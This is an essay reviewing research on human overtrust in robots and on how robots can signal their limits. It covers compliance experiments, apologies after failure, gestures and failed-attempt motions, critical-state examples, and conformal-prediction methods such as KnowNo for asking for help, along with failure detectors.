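The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Only the second option is realistic, but their own result casts doubt on whether it would be enough. Half the participants had watched the robot get lost, a fairly clear sign of malfunction, and they still followed it. A warning might work better if it appeared when the person is deciding which way to go.

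### Were these people trusting the robot?

Both experiments measure trust by compliance, but people may comply because they trust the researchers, want to be polite, or see no better option.

Robinette and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether following the robot meant they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, object that this question may have nudged people towards saying yes and hidden their other reasons for following it. They asked "Why did you comply?" instead. In their first study, 46 people watched videos of robots giving instructions and said in an interview what they would do. One robot had a roughly human upper body and the other was a small box on wheels.

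| Instruction | Would obey the humanlike robot | Would obey the box on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it to the fire assembly point | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over some identification | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

Participants had no record of the robots' performance to judge by, and many of their reasons concerned appearance. The humanlike robot's broad shoulders reminded people of a policeman or a guide, which counted in its favor in a fire. Some people found the box cute and therefore trustworthy. Neither impression is good evidence of competence. People may also act differently in a smoke-filled corridor than they say they would after watching a video.

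Trust in the researchers probably explains a good part of the Hertfordshire result. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015), in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, report that several participants said they had obeyed "because it was an experiment". A few said they had been in "autopilot mode", absorbed by the novelty. Participants may also see the robot as an extension of the researcher, and feel safe because a university has approved the study. Neither Salem's experiment nor Robinette's can separate trust in the researchers from trust in the robot, because every instruction in both came as part of a university study. Researchers cannot easily solve this problem by adding real danger, since an ethics board is unlikely to approve it.

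Serena Booth tested a robot on people who had not come for an experiment. At a student residence, the robot asked people to let it into the building. Robohub reports that people on their own let it in 19% of the time, while groups did so 71% of the time. People on their own complied far less often than participants in the two laboratory experiments, although letting an unfamiliar robot into a residence may also seem riskier than pouring juice on a plant. Only one of the 108 participants asked the robot whether it had card access.

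When Booth's robot carried a box of cookies, people on their own were as likely as groups to let it in. Washburn and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that many who let it in later said they had recognised it as a security risk. That is a reason to doubt the label, because someone who sees the risk and opens the door anyway has not necessarily overestimated the robot and may just have found it awkward to refuse.

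*Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes an experiment in which people took turns with a humanoid robot to pick bricks of different values. On the first move, people could plainly see a brick of the highest possible value. In about 30% of cases, they followed the robot's indication and picked a brick they could not see instead. The researchers suspected overtrust but accepted that people might have been trying to be kind to the robot.

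Obedience to the robot as an authority seems a weaker explanation. According to Washburn and colleagues, nobody in Salem's experiment gave the robot's authority as a reason. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a study in which a robot persuaded people about 60% of the time when presented as a peer, but only about 25% of men and 45% of women when presented as an authority. Robots can still exert some pressure. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants who wanted to stop a visual search task continued for up to 11 minutes because a robot coach urged them to, though they complied less than with a human coach.

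In the fire experiment, people may have seen no alternative to following the robot. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of Robinette's participants noticed the doorway they had come in through. Someone who knows of no other way out is not obviously wrong to follow a robot that got lost once. To distinguish this from overtrust, an experimenter would need to make sure that everyone knew about the other exit.

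Washburn and colleagues ran an experiment in a university library, and their result appears to conflict with the earlier ones. Students followed a delivery robot, which an operator secretly controlled, to a door marked as an alarmed emergency exit. Nobody opened the door in 14 trials, but this was hardly a refusal, because the robot only beeped and participants were unsure what they were supposed to do. The three people who saw the robot nudge the door all decided that it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. Failure did change people's judgement here, perhaps because the mistake was happening while they decided what to do.

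Kannan, Yu and colleagues replicated Salem's study in an unpublished student paper, *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* They found no significant difference even in reported trust, but they apparently had about three people in each group.

The experiments are good evidence that a visible failure does not reliably stop people from following a robot, but they don't show well whether people follow it because they think it is competent. People's reasons matter at home, where no researcher is present. If participants obeyed because they trusted the university, they might be more careful with a robot they had bought, or they might trust its manufacturer in the same way. One of Salem's participants assumed that somebody had programmed the robot "to do the right thing", and a customer could easily assume the same. Salem and Dautenhahn worry about a person with dementia whose faulty robot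 repeats a reminder to take the same dose of medicine. That person could take an overdose whether they trusted the robot, its maker or the relative who installed it.

### Robots that converse through language models

Scripts or hidden operators controlled much of the robots' behaviour in these experiments. A robot with a language model can hold an open conversation, which might strengthen the effect of speech that Cha and colleagues found.

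*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) describes a pilot study run in late 2025. Participants worked alone in a room with a small mobile robot that managed the whole conversation without human help. In one puzzle, they had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In another, they had to work out a location from technical logs that the robot could not read, so it could offer only general advice. The robot mostly just answered questions for some participants, while for others it also offered encouragement and help when it detected hesitation or frustration, with lines such as "I can tell you're frustrated, don't worry!"

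People trusted the more responsive robot significantly more when the conversation worked reasonably well, but they did not solve the puzzles reliably better with it. The study was small, and the final groups were not fully random because some participants dropped out. It also used puzzles, so it is not direct evidence that fluent conversation makes people expect more physical skill.

The library experiment comes a little closer, although its robot used set phrases rather than a language model. When the robot spoke instead of beeping, participants rated it as clearer and tended to rate it as less faulty. They were also less inclined to think that someone was controlling it remotely, although someone was. Participants reported noticing an emergency exit right beside them in none of the six trials with speech, compared with six of the 14 trials with sounds alone. These numbers are tiny, but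 if the effect is real, a talking robot could make people worse at spotting evidence that it has gone wrong.

Fluent speech seems likely to raise expectations of physical skill, but the direct evidence is the modest effect Cha found using scripted small talk in videos. Inferring physical skill from speech may also be more reasonable now than it was in 2015. In HomeBody, the same general-purpose model interprets a person's request and plans the robot's actions, so a sensible reply is some evidence of a sensible plan, but it is no evidence that the gripper can hold a wet glass. Developers can at least check that a robot describes itself accurately. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, includes tests of whether a robot truthfully reports its limits, such as being unable to climb stairs.

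### Apologies after a failure

Cha and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people were more forgiving of a breakdown if the robot had warned them or apologised. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants liked a robot that made mistakes significantly more than one that performed flawlessly. Liking a robot is different from trusting it, but an owner who is fond of a clumsy robot may be slow to stop using it.

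*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* describes an online experiment in which people checked ten boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. The robot made several mistakes, and after each one it apologised, promised to do better or denied the error. How well the apologies and promises restored trust depended on how much of a mind people thought the robot had, a belief that does not affect how accurately the robot picks boxes.

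An apology can therefore restore trust, at least for some people, without the robot becoming more competent, but this is not always harmful. Suppose a robot carries cups safely 80% of the time. If its owner sees it drop one and lowers their estimate to 50%, an apology that raises the estimate to 75% makes it more accurate. If the owner still estimates 85% after the accident, an apology that raises this to 95% makes it less accurate. The robot has no information about its owner's estimate, so its apology could have either effect.

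An apology would be more useful if it included the reason for the failure. An owner who hears "I'm sorry, I dropped the cup because it was wet" knows to dry the next one or carry it themselves, whereas after "I'm sorry, I'll do better" they might hand over another wet cup. The explanation has to be true, though, and a language model can produce a plausible reason even when the robot has no measurement of what went wrong.

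## Experiments in which robots signalled their limits

A robot that signals its limits before it fails, rather than apologising afterwards, gives people a chance to help or to keep the task from it. Researchers have tested signals using words, gestures, movements that act out a failed attempt, and selected examples of the robot's behaviour. People mostly understood the signals. It is less clear that they then relied on the robots more sensibly, partly because only the gesture experiments gave them a chance to act.

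### Saying what the robot cannot do

ROBO-GUIDE, a mobile robot at the University of Sheffield, leads visitors to a laboratory but cannot press the lift buttons. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) showed 364 people a 90-second video in which the robot asks a visitor to press them. Each person saw one of four versions, in which the robot stated its limitation ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), its intention (asking the visitor to press the button "to call the lift"), both, or neither (the control).

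| Average rating | Robot stated its limitation | Robot did not |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the robot | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Ambiguity of its requests (lower is clearer) | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| Willingness to use it | 4.57 | 4.26 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Stating an intention made people like the robot slightly more, but it did not make them more willing to use it, and on its own it made the requests a little less clear.

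The paper's title overstates the result, because participants did not have to help the robot. They watched someone else press the button and then filled in a questionnaire. The limitation statements were also friendlier than the others, and one of them, "good thing you're here to do that for me", flatters the visitor as well as admitting a limit. When Cameron and colleagues analysed why people were more willing to use the robot, they could trace the effect to liking the robot but not to the clearer requests, so the friendliness of the statements may have mattered more than the admission of limits.

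Neither trust in the robot's honesty nor trust in its competence changed significantly. Cameron had expected the admission to raise trust in its honesty. For calibration, no change is arguably the right result, because being unable to reach a button does not make the robot worse at finding the laboratory, and it found the laboratory in every video.

### Gestures that come before a mistake

ROBO-GUIDE's limit is fixed, so a regular visitor needs to hear about it only once, but a robot that carries some cups safely and spills others has to give a signal each time. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues tested gestures as signals in two experiments (*Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, 2016). The robot's gestures either predicted poor performance or were unrelated to it. People who had learned the connection acted straight after a warning gesture, which limited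 the damage from the robot's mistakes, and they rated the robot as more trustworthy than the comparison group did. Both groups saw gestures, so the benefit presumably came from what the gestures predicted rather than from the robot seeming more expressive.

This is the most encouraging of the four approaches because people intervened at the right moment. But they had to learn what the gestures meant. A guest who needed to intervene but had not learned them would just see a robot moving its arm.

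A gesture can be a false alarm, like the warning light for wet glasses, and people may learn to ignore it. This warning fatigue can set in even when the warnings are useful. Suppose a robot carries 50 cups a day and would spill one of them. It gives a warning before 90% of spills and 10% of safe trips, so the owner gets about six warnings a day, of which five are false. If looking up takes the owner 1 unit of effort and preventing a spill saves 10, responding to every warning takes 5.8 units a day and saves 9. The owner should therefore keep responding, but many people would stop after a week in which 34 out of 41 warnings were false.

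None of the experiments in this section lasted long enough to show whether people tire of a signal. If they do, one remedy might be for the robot to warn them only when they need it. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish static methods, which give everyone the same information, from adaptive ones, in which the system first assesses whether the user is relying on it too much or too little. They suggest that too little or too much engagement from the user could trigger a response. A household robot might then warn its owner only if they have stopped watching it. The robot would have to monitor its owner, which some households will dislike. It would also need a sound estimate of its own chance of failure, which is a separate engineering problem.

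### Acting out a failed attempt

When a person tries to lift something too heavy, an onlooker can usually tell what they are trying to do and why it isn't working. A robot that can't lift a cup may stop with its gripper around it, which could also mean that its battery is flat or its software has crashed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, wrote a program that computes a movement that better shows what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

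Their idea is to use the rest of the robot's body to imitate what the gripper would have done. If the cup had been lighter, the gripper would have risen. It can't rise, so it stays where it is and the elbow rises instead, which makes the robot look as if it is straining. In slightly simplified notation, the program looks for the sequence of body positions *ξ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

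Σ *d*(*m*ᵢ, *g*) + (1/*λ*) Σ ‖*ξ*ₜ₊₁ − *ξ*ₜ‖²

Here *g* is the movement the gripper would have made in a successful lift, and *m*ᵢ is the movement of another point on the body, such as the elbow, the shoulder or the base. The function *d* is low when the two movements match. The second sum penalizes large jumps between consecutive positions, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. The program must also keep the gripper on the cup and avoid collisions.

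The robot's motion depends heavily on how the program scores the match between the elbow's movement and the one the gripper would have made. Suppose the gripper would have risen 20 centimetres, and the elbow can either rise 15 centimetres vertically or move 25 centimetres at an angle of 45 degrees. A simple score multiplies the lengths of the two movements by the cosine of the angle between them. The vertical movement scores 300 and the slanted one about 354, so the program selects the slanted one because it is longer. With such a score, the robot in Kwon's simulation twisted its elbow towards its centre in an exaggerated way. Cubing the cosine gives direction more weight. The vertical movement still scores 300, but the slanted one drops to about 177, so the robot lifts its elbow.

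Kwon and her co-authors ran two preliminary studies, with 60 people each, to decide how fast the robot should move and how many times it should repeat its attempt. People found the robot's goal and its problem clearest when it made the attempt quickly, returned at a moderate speed, and did this three times.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, including lifting the cup and pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the computed movement. The other half saw the robot approach the object, back away and return, also three times and at the same speeds. The comparison was demanding because this second movement came from the best existing automatic method. Among people who saw the computed movement, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. The gain was largest for pushing the shelf. The heavy cup illustrates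 the method well, but the gain there was smaller because reaching for a cup already suggests that the robot is trying to lift it.

People found it harder to work out why the robot had failed. The computed movement improved the average rank of the correct cause from 3.02 to 1.98 out of five. This probably understates how well people understood the failure, because one of the alternatives was that the robot was not strong enough, which is also a reasonable answer when the cup is too heavy.

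The method works only for failures in which the gripper cannot move to where it should go. It cannot show problems with grasping or perception, so it would not warn people that a robot drops wet glasses. It also starts only once the robot has reached its limit, which rules out most false alarms but leaves the person less time to prevent harm than a gesture made in advance would.

### Choosing examples that matter

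People could also learn a robot's limits before they start using it. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) studied how to do this for a learned policy, a neural network that chooses what a robot does in each situation. Nobody can watch a policy in every situation, and a summary such as a million miles without an accident doesn't help people work out which situations it still cannot handle. They therefore propose showing people only the policy's critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most.

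To find critical situations, a program takes the policy's estimates of how well each possible action would turn out and subtracts the average from the highest. Suppose a car can steer in five ways. On an empty road, the estimates might be 9, 10, 10, 10 and 9. The highest is only 0.4 above the average, so the choice hardly matters. If another car suddenly blocks the lane, one way of steering might still score 10 while the other four score −80. The gap is then 72, and the program marks the situation as critical.

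A list of a policy's critical states is useful only if most states are not critical. Ordinary training can produce a policy that allows only one exact action in each state, which would make every state critical. Huang's team avoided this with a training method that rewards the policy for acting randomly wherever the choice of action makes little difference.

The method shows people critical states, which are states that the policy treats as important but may handle well. Pagliarani and colleagues describe them as states where the policy is likely to fail, which isn't quite right. The user has to notice that an action is wrong or that an important situation is missing. If a car's critical states include pedestrians on a crossing but never pedestrians elsewhere, a passenger should be ready to take over when someone steps into the road away from a crossing.

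In the first of two online studies, 72 people judged a policy for playing Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. The researchers built each set of examples by hand to contain at most one kind of error. Seeing the paddle make a wrong move sharply reduced trust. Leaving out an important situation did not significantly reduce trust, although people tended to take over a little more often. This is a serious weakness because missing situations are the errors people most need to catch and the hardest to see.

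The Pong study also bears on the objection that people who keep hearing where a machine could go wrong may stop using it where it works. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in critical situations still said they would take control in a similar one. Those interventions were needless, but the examples did not clearly cause them, because people who had only heard that the policy won 95% of its games tended to take over even more often. Taking over in Pong also has no downside. Unnecessary caution does much more harm to someone who cannot lift a cup without the robot, and none of these experiments measured that harm.

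The second study had 60 participants and used two policies for steering a simulated car past slower traffic. One policy crashed about once in 700 time steps and the other about once in 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. Some participants saw ten critical states from each policy, others saw each policy drive for a minute, and the rest saw randomly chosen moments.

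Only people who had seen critical states said they would take control significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one. In questionnaires they also tended to prefer the better policy, though not significantly. This suggests that the examples improved resolution, since people's reliance reflected a difference in quality that barely showed in the crash rates. But the group that saw critical states was also less inclined than the other two groups to take control from either policy, including the one with the obvious gaps.

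### When candour raises trust

Learning about a machine's limits often makes people trust it more. In Kwon's study, both robots failed at the task. When participants compared them at the end, they rated the one with the computed movement as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it again. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which telling people about an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations raised their trust even when the vehicle's capability was low.

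If people favour a robot because of how it discloses its limits, a company could sell more robots without improving them by making them strain endearingly to lift a heavy cup or admit their faults in a charming voice. Wischnewski's survey classes trust based on reputation or humanlike features as unwarranted, and trust based on an appealing show of honesty could be unwarranted too.

However, some of the extra trust may be justified. In Khastgir's experiment, the information also reduced accidents with the low-capability vehicle. Similarly, an owner who knows that a robot drops wet glasses benefits more from it than one who hands it every glass. Knowing its limits makes the same robot more useful, so it is reasonable to be more willing to use it, but not to believe that it drops fewer wet glasses.

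An experiment could separate the effect of what a robot says about its limits from the effect of how it says it by varying the two independently. One robot would say in a friendly voice that it isn't perfect, and another would say in a flat voice that it drops wet glasses. If people delegate more to the friendly robot for all tasks, they are responding to its manner. If they keep only the wet glasses away from the other robot, they are using the information.

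### How researchers measure calibration

Most studies cannot show whether trust is too high or too low. The commonest method, according to Wischnewski and colleagues, is to compare people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one, and to count it as calibrated if they trust the reliable one more. Other researchers calculate how closely trust and reliability are correlated. Invented figures for three robots show how both methods can mislead:

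| True success rate | People's average estimate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | +40 |
| 70% | 94% | +24 |
| 90% | 98% | +8 |

People rank the three robots in the right order, and their estimates correlate perfectly with the robots' actual abilities. But they overestimate all three, the worst one by so much that they would probably give it jobs it cannot do.

Huang's driving study provides evidence that critical states helped people tell two policies apart, but not that people trusted either policy the right amount. They became more willing to leave both policies in control, which could have corrected excessive caution or moved them towards overtrust.

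A stricter method measures how far participants depart from what a well-informed person would do. Of the 96 papers in Wischnewski's survey, 18 used a behavioural measure of this kind. In one of them, by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate some of the images to an automated aid. The researchers could calculate from the aid's reliability how many images it made sense to delegate. Delegating 18 might count as overtrust, and delegating only 10 as undertrust. This measure is still imperfect, because someone who delegates too many images may only be trying to save effort.

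A household version would be fairly easy to design. Participants would get a mixture of wet and dry glasses and a robot that handles one kind better than the other. Researchers would count how many of each kind participants handed over, with and without a warning. This would measure specificity directly, which a rating of trust in the robot as a whole cannot do.

### Telling people compared with letting them find out

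Ventura, Katzke and colleagues measured trust against performance in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study that involved no robot. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom, none recruited for medical expertise, to judge 15 predictions from an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced it.

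Participants first received one of five introductions. The most basic had no examples, and others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer a great deal, even though the skin was the same.

The disclosure had small and inconsistent effects. Compared with the most basic introduction, it changed people's ratings of individual predictions on some measures. It did not significantly change their answers to a general trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for how trusting people were beforehand. Showing good examples instead of bad ones had no detectable effect.

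Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experienced mattered more than the introduction they heard beforehand. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because the AI's accuracy differed between sets. Even people who gave every prediction the same rating would have been closer to the AI's actual performance with some sets than with others. The gap was much smaller in the trust ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

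People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not tell them which predictions were correct. A robot's owner usually gets better feedback, because failures such as a dropped cup are easy to see. Experience may therefore teach people more about a robot than about a diagnostic program, at least where they can see the failures and safely let them happen. Still, the study suggests that a list of limitations packaged with a robot will do little by itself to calibrate trust.

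### Proposals for measuring and teaching limits

In their October 2026 framework, Pagliarani and colleagues make three proposals that address some of these problems, but they have not tested any of the proposals.

One approach is to measure a signed error, the difference between what people think a robot can do and what tests show it can do. If a patient expects a robot to hand over a cup successfully 95% of the time and it succeeds 85% of the time, the error is +10 percentage points. A patient who expects 60% has an error of −25 points. Researchers could measure the same error for the distance at which the robot can sense a person or the amount of contact it can safely tolerate. Pagliarani's group wants overestimates and underestimates reported separately because they can cancel out in an average. If half the patients on a ward are 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low,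 the average error is zero even though every patient is off by 20 points.

Researchers would also record people's behaviour in the same session, such as how often they intervene, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull away from it. In the framework's main example, a humanoid with soft arms hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Staff would compare the force the patient expects from the arms with the measured force, and offer a demonstration if the patient overestimates the danger.

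The second proposal, capability onboarding, is a structured first session in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Owners of partially automated cars often learn the system's limits by watching it fail during their first few drives. A household robot could instead begin by carrying a dry plastic cup, then a wet one, while its owner watches. This would let people see failures, which Ventura's participants did not. Dangerous tasks would need more care. For example, a robot that lifts people could demonstrate its limits with a weighted dummy.

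A single onboarding session would not be enough for long, because what owners learn goes out of date as the robot improves. Pagliarani's group points out that the robot's hardware may also wear out while the owner grows more confident. They are most concerned about people who come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers, which a single-session study cannot detect. Repeating the onboarding after a major update or a long run without failures could help, although owners may find this as tiresome as frequent warnings.

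Their third proposal is a shared vocabulary of signals for capabilities and limitations, standardised as traffic signals are. People would learn the signals once and recognise them on any robot, which would help the guest who doesn't know what a warning gesture means. But the signals would also need a common threshold. If an amber light means that one company's robot fails one time in five and that another's fails one time in fifty, people who recognise the light will still misjudge at least one of the robots.

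## Robots that estimate their own uncertainty and ask for help

A robot can signal only the limits it can detect. In most of the experiments on signals, the researchers knew in advance when the robot would fail and decided when it should warn people. A household robot has to judge for itself when it might fail and when to warn people. It can be uncertain about what its owner wants, whether it can do the job, and whether a job it has started is going wrong.

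### KnowNo and the ambiguous request

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that several later systems build on. In the paper's introductory example, an owner asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model plans the robot's next step. Such models are often confident when they are wrong, so KnowNo does not assume that the model's confidence is accurate.

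The language model first writes several possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. KnowNo labels them A to D, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and gives the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question. The model's confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that letter. KnowNo uses letters because a language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so a long description tends to score lower than a short one even when both steps are equally sensible.

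A model with a confidence of 0.85 may not be right 85% of the time. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares the model's confidence in a new case with its confidence in earlier cases where the right answer is known. The method produces a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. If the set has exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

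### A worked example

Suppose developers collect 19 requests typical of the robot's work, called calibration cases, and record the correct option for each. They score each case as 1 minus the confidence the model assigned to the correct option, so a high score means low confidence in that option.

The developers accept an error rate of 20%. With *N* calibration cases and a permitted error rate *ε*, the rule is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Here that position is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If the 16th score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30.

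| Confidence in options A, B and C | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | A | Acts on A |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | A and B | Asks which of the two is right |

If four options received 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, none would remain, and the robot would also stop for help.

If a new request comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the sorted list. In the lowest 16 positions, the score is no larger than 0.70, so the robot keeps the correct option. Using the 16th score as the cutoff therefore keeps the correct option 16 times in 20, or 80% of the time.

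This argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often instead of making more mistakes. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. KnowNo still reached the target for correct plans, but it would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

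### What the guarantee does not cover

The 80% is an average over similar cases, and the rate could differ widely between them. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are about dishes and 20 are about medicine. The robot could keep the right option for 72 of the dish requests and only 8 of the medicine requests and still meet the target. An owner who expected 80% for medicine would be making the same mistake as the one who relied on a robot's average success with wet and dry glasses.

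Developers could calibrate the robot separately for medicine and allow an error rate of only 1%, but they would then need at least 99 calibration cases about medicine. With fewer, the cutoff would fall beyond the end of the list of calibration scores, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask for help every time.

The calibration cases may also be unrepresentative by chance. With only 19 cases, the true rate for a particular set commonly differs from 80% by about nine percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave them a 99% chance of drawing a set that met their target.

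The guarantee no longer holds if a calibrated robot moves to another kitchen, or if a baby arrives and the family starts asking for different things. Ren and his co-authors suggest that a robot could collect calibration cases from its own user. Labelling 400 simple cases took them about an hour and a half, but a household that made ten requests a day would need 40 days to produce that many.

KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee does not cover failures in carrying out an acceptable plan, such as a gripper slipping, which account for the 11-point difference. It also does not cover mistakes in recognising objects, because the method takes the list of objects in the room as given.

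Chores with several steps need a further adjustment, because a robot that kept the right option 80% of the time at each of five independent steps would keep it at all five only 33% of the time. KnowNo scores each sequence of steps by the lowest confidence the model had in any correct step and calibrates on that score, so the target applies to the whole chore. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes. It completed the task 74% of the time, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help.

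However, the arm needed help in 92% of those trials. The researchers had made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so a household robot might ask less often. Still, the success rate measures the robot and the person together, and it depends on the person answering correctly. Ren and colleagues state that they assume correct answers, but they did not test this assumption.

### Ambiguous requests and incapable robots

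A short answer from its owner is enough when a robot is uncertain because the request was vague, but won't help if the robot can't do the task at all. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that separates the two cases by checking what the robot's movements would achieve before it makes them.

The robot generates ten possible movements. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what the cameras would show after a movement, predicts the result of each. Another model describes each result in words, for example that the block ends up in the right-hand hole. A verifier compares these descriptions with the request. The verifier's options include "none of the above", and conformal prediction determines which options to keep.

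If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks the owner what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm through the task and learns from the correction. This last request is much more demanding because the helper must be able to operate the arm. A home robot might send such requests to a remote operator and leave questions about meaning to the owner.

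One of the researchers' requests was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. Suppose all ten movements the model can choose from would put it in the right-hand hole. A model asked to pick the best option will choose one of them with great confidence, even though the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list the possible meanings of the request, with a probability for each, and then match the movements to them. If the model gives left-handedness a probability of 15%, "none of the above" receives about 15% of the confidence instead of almost none. Having the model reason step by step before answering was simpler but often backfired. The model found ambiguity where there was none, and in some tests the robot would have asked a question nearly every time.

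One study tested a physical robot arm on 20 vague requests, such as "move the cup to a bin" when one bin was for clean cups and the other for dirty ones.

| Share of 20 ambiguous requests | Did what the user wanted | Rightly stopped for help | Did the wrong thing | Stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without calibration | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| With calibration and questions | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
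| After also learning from corrections | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Calibration cut the number of wrong actions from eight to two. Learning from corrections then raised the success rate, but it also raised the number of wrong actions to four, and the robot no longer stopped for help in any trial. Twenty trials are too few to rule out chance. If the effect is real, owners who had learned to expect the robot to stop when it couldn't do something would have to revise that expectation just as the robot was improving.

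The method depends on accurate predictions. A world model trained on few examples of wet glasses may wrongly predict a safe delivery, making the robot overconfident. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions and their descriptions are correct. The system fell slightly short of its target on tasks that required precise insertion, which they attribute to the difficulty of simulating contact between objects.

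### Estimating gaps in training

A robot can check whether its training included anything like the present situation, rather than predict an outcome. More training examples can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, but not uncertainty that comes from a vague request.

One established way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train two policies and see where they disagree, which is expensive. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, need only one. A vision-language-action policy turns its camera images, the instruction and the position of its arm into a long list of numbers before it chooses a movement. Their method measures how far this list is from the lists produced by the training demonstrations. With a single demonstration at distance *d*, and leaving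 out a small correction for noise, the uncertainty is

*u* = 1 − exp(−*d*²/*ℓ*²)

where *ℓ* sets how quickly familiarity fades. The uncertainty is 0 for an exact match, 0.63 at a distance of *ℓ* and 0.98 at twice that distance. With many demonstrations, the calculation combines their influence.

In simulation, the scores correlated with the policy's success rates across ten tasks about as well as the disagreement between two policies did, with averages of 0.77 and 0.75. But the number of demonstrations the policy had received for each task did at least as well, at 0.82. The scores mostly detected which tasks the policy had never learned, which could help a manufacturer decide which chores a robot should decline.

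An owner also wants to know whether the robot will manage a particular cup in a particular place, and the scores predicted this poorly. Keller and colleagues measured how well the scores separated starting positions that led to failure from those that led to success within the same task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score reached 0.61. Part of this weakness may be unavoidable, because after some further training 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no estimate made at the start can predict.

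The researchers also simulated asking for help, using a stronger policy as a stand-in for a person. The robot had to hand over 70 to 74% of cases to keep the combined success rate within two percentage points of the helper's own. The robot's own policy was weak, failing about half the time even after further training, so a better robot would presumably hand over fewer cases.

A robot may also be able to follow an instruction whose wording is new to it. The method recognised strongly reworded instructions almost perfectly, but asking the owner about them was unnecessary whenever the robot could have followed them anyway. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion. Signals from inside a policy are easy to obtain and available at every moment, but they describe the model and are only indirectly related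 to whether the task succeeds. A person's verdict is more closely related to task success but takes much more effort to obtain.

### Noticing a failure as it happens

Much can go wrong after a robot starts a task, so some researchers monitor it while it works. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a small network to track a policy's internal activity at each step and raise an alarm when the attempt seems to be failing.

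The researchers had recordings of whole attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure, but most of a failed attempt may be fine. A robot that picks up a carrot properly and then misses the bowl has still performed a good grasp, and a detector trained to treat every moment of the attempt as a failure will learn to flag good grasps as failures. The researchers instead trained the detector to make its highest failure score in a failed attempt exceed its highest in a successful one. They also trained it to keep its scores higher after their sharpest jump than before it.

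The detector was tested on a physical robot arm whose policy succeeded in 61% of attempts at cube tasks and 64% of attempts at kitchen tasks. On tasks that were not in the detector's training data, its balanced accuracy was 91% for cubes and 97% for the kitchen. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag. In simulation, the detector took about a millisecond per step, while a vision-language model that analyzed the video took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

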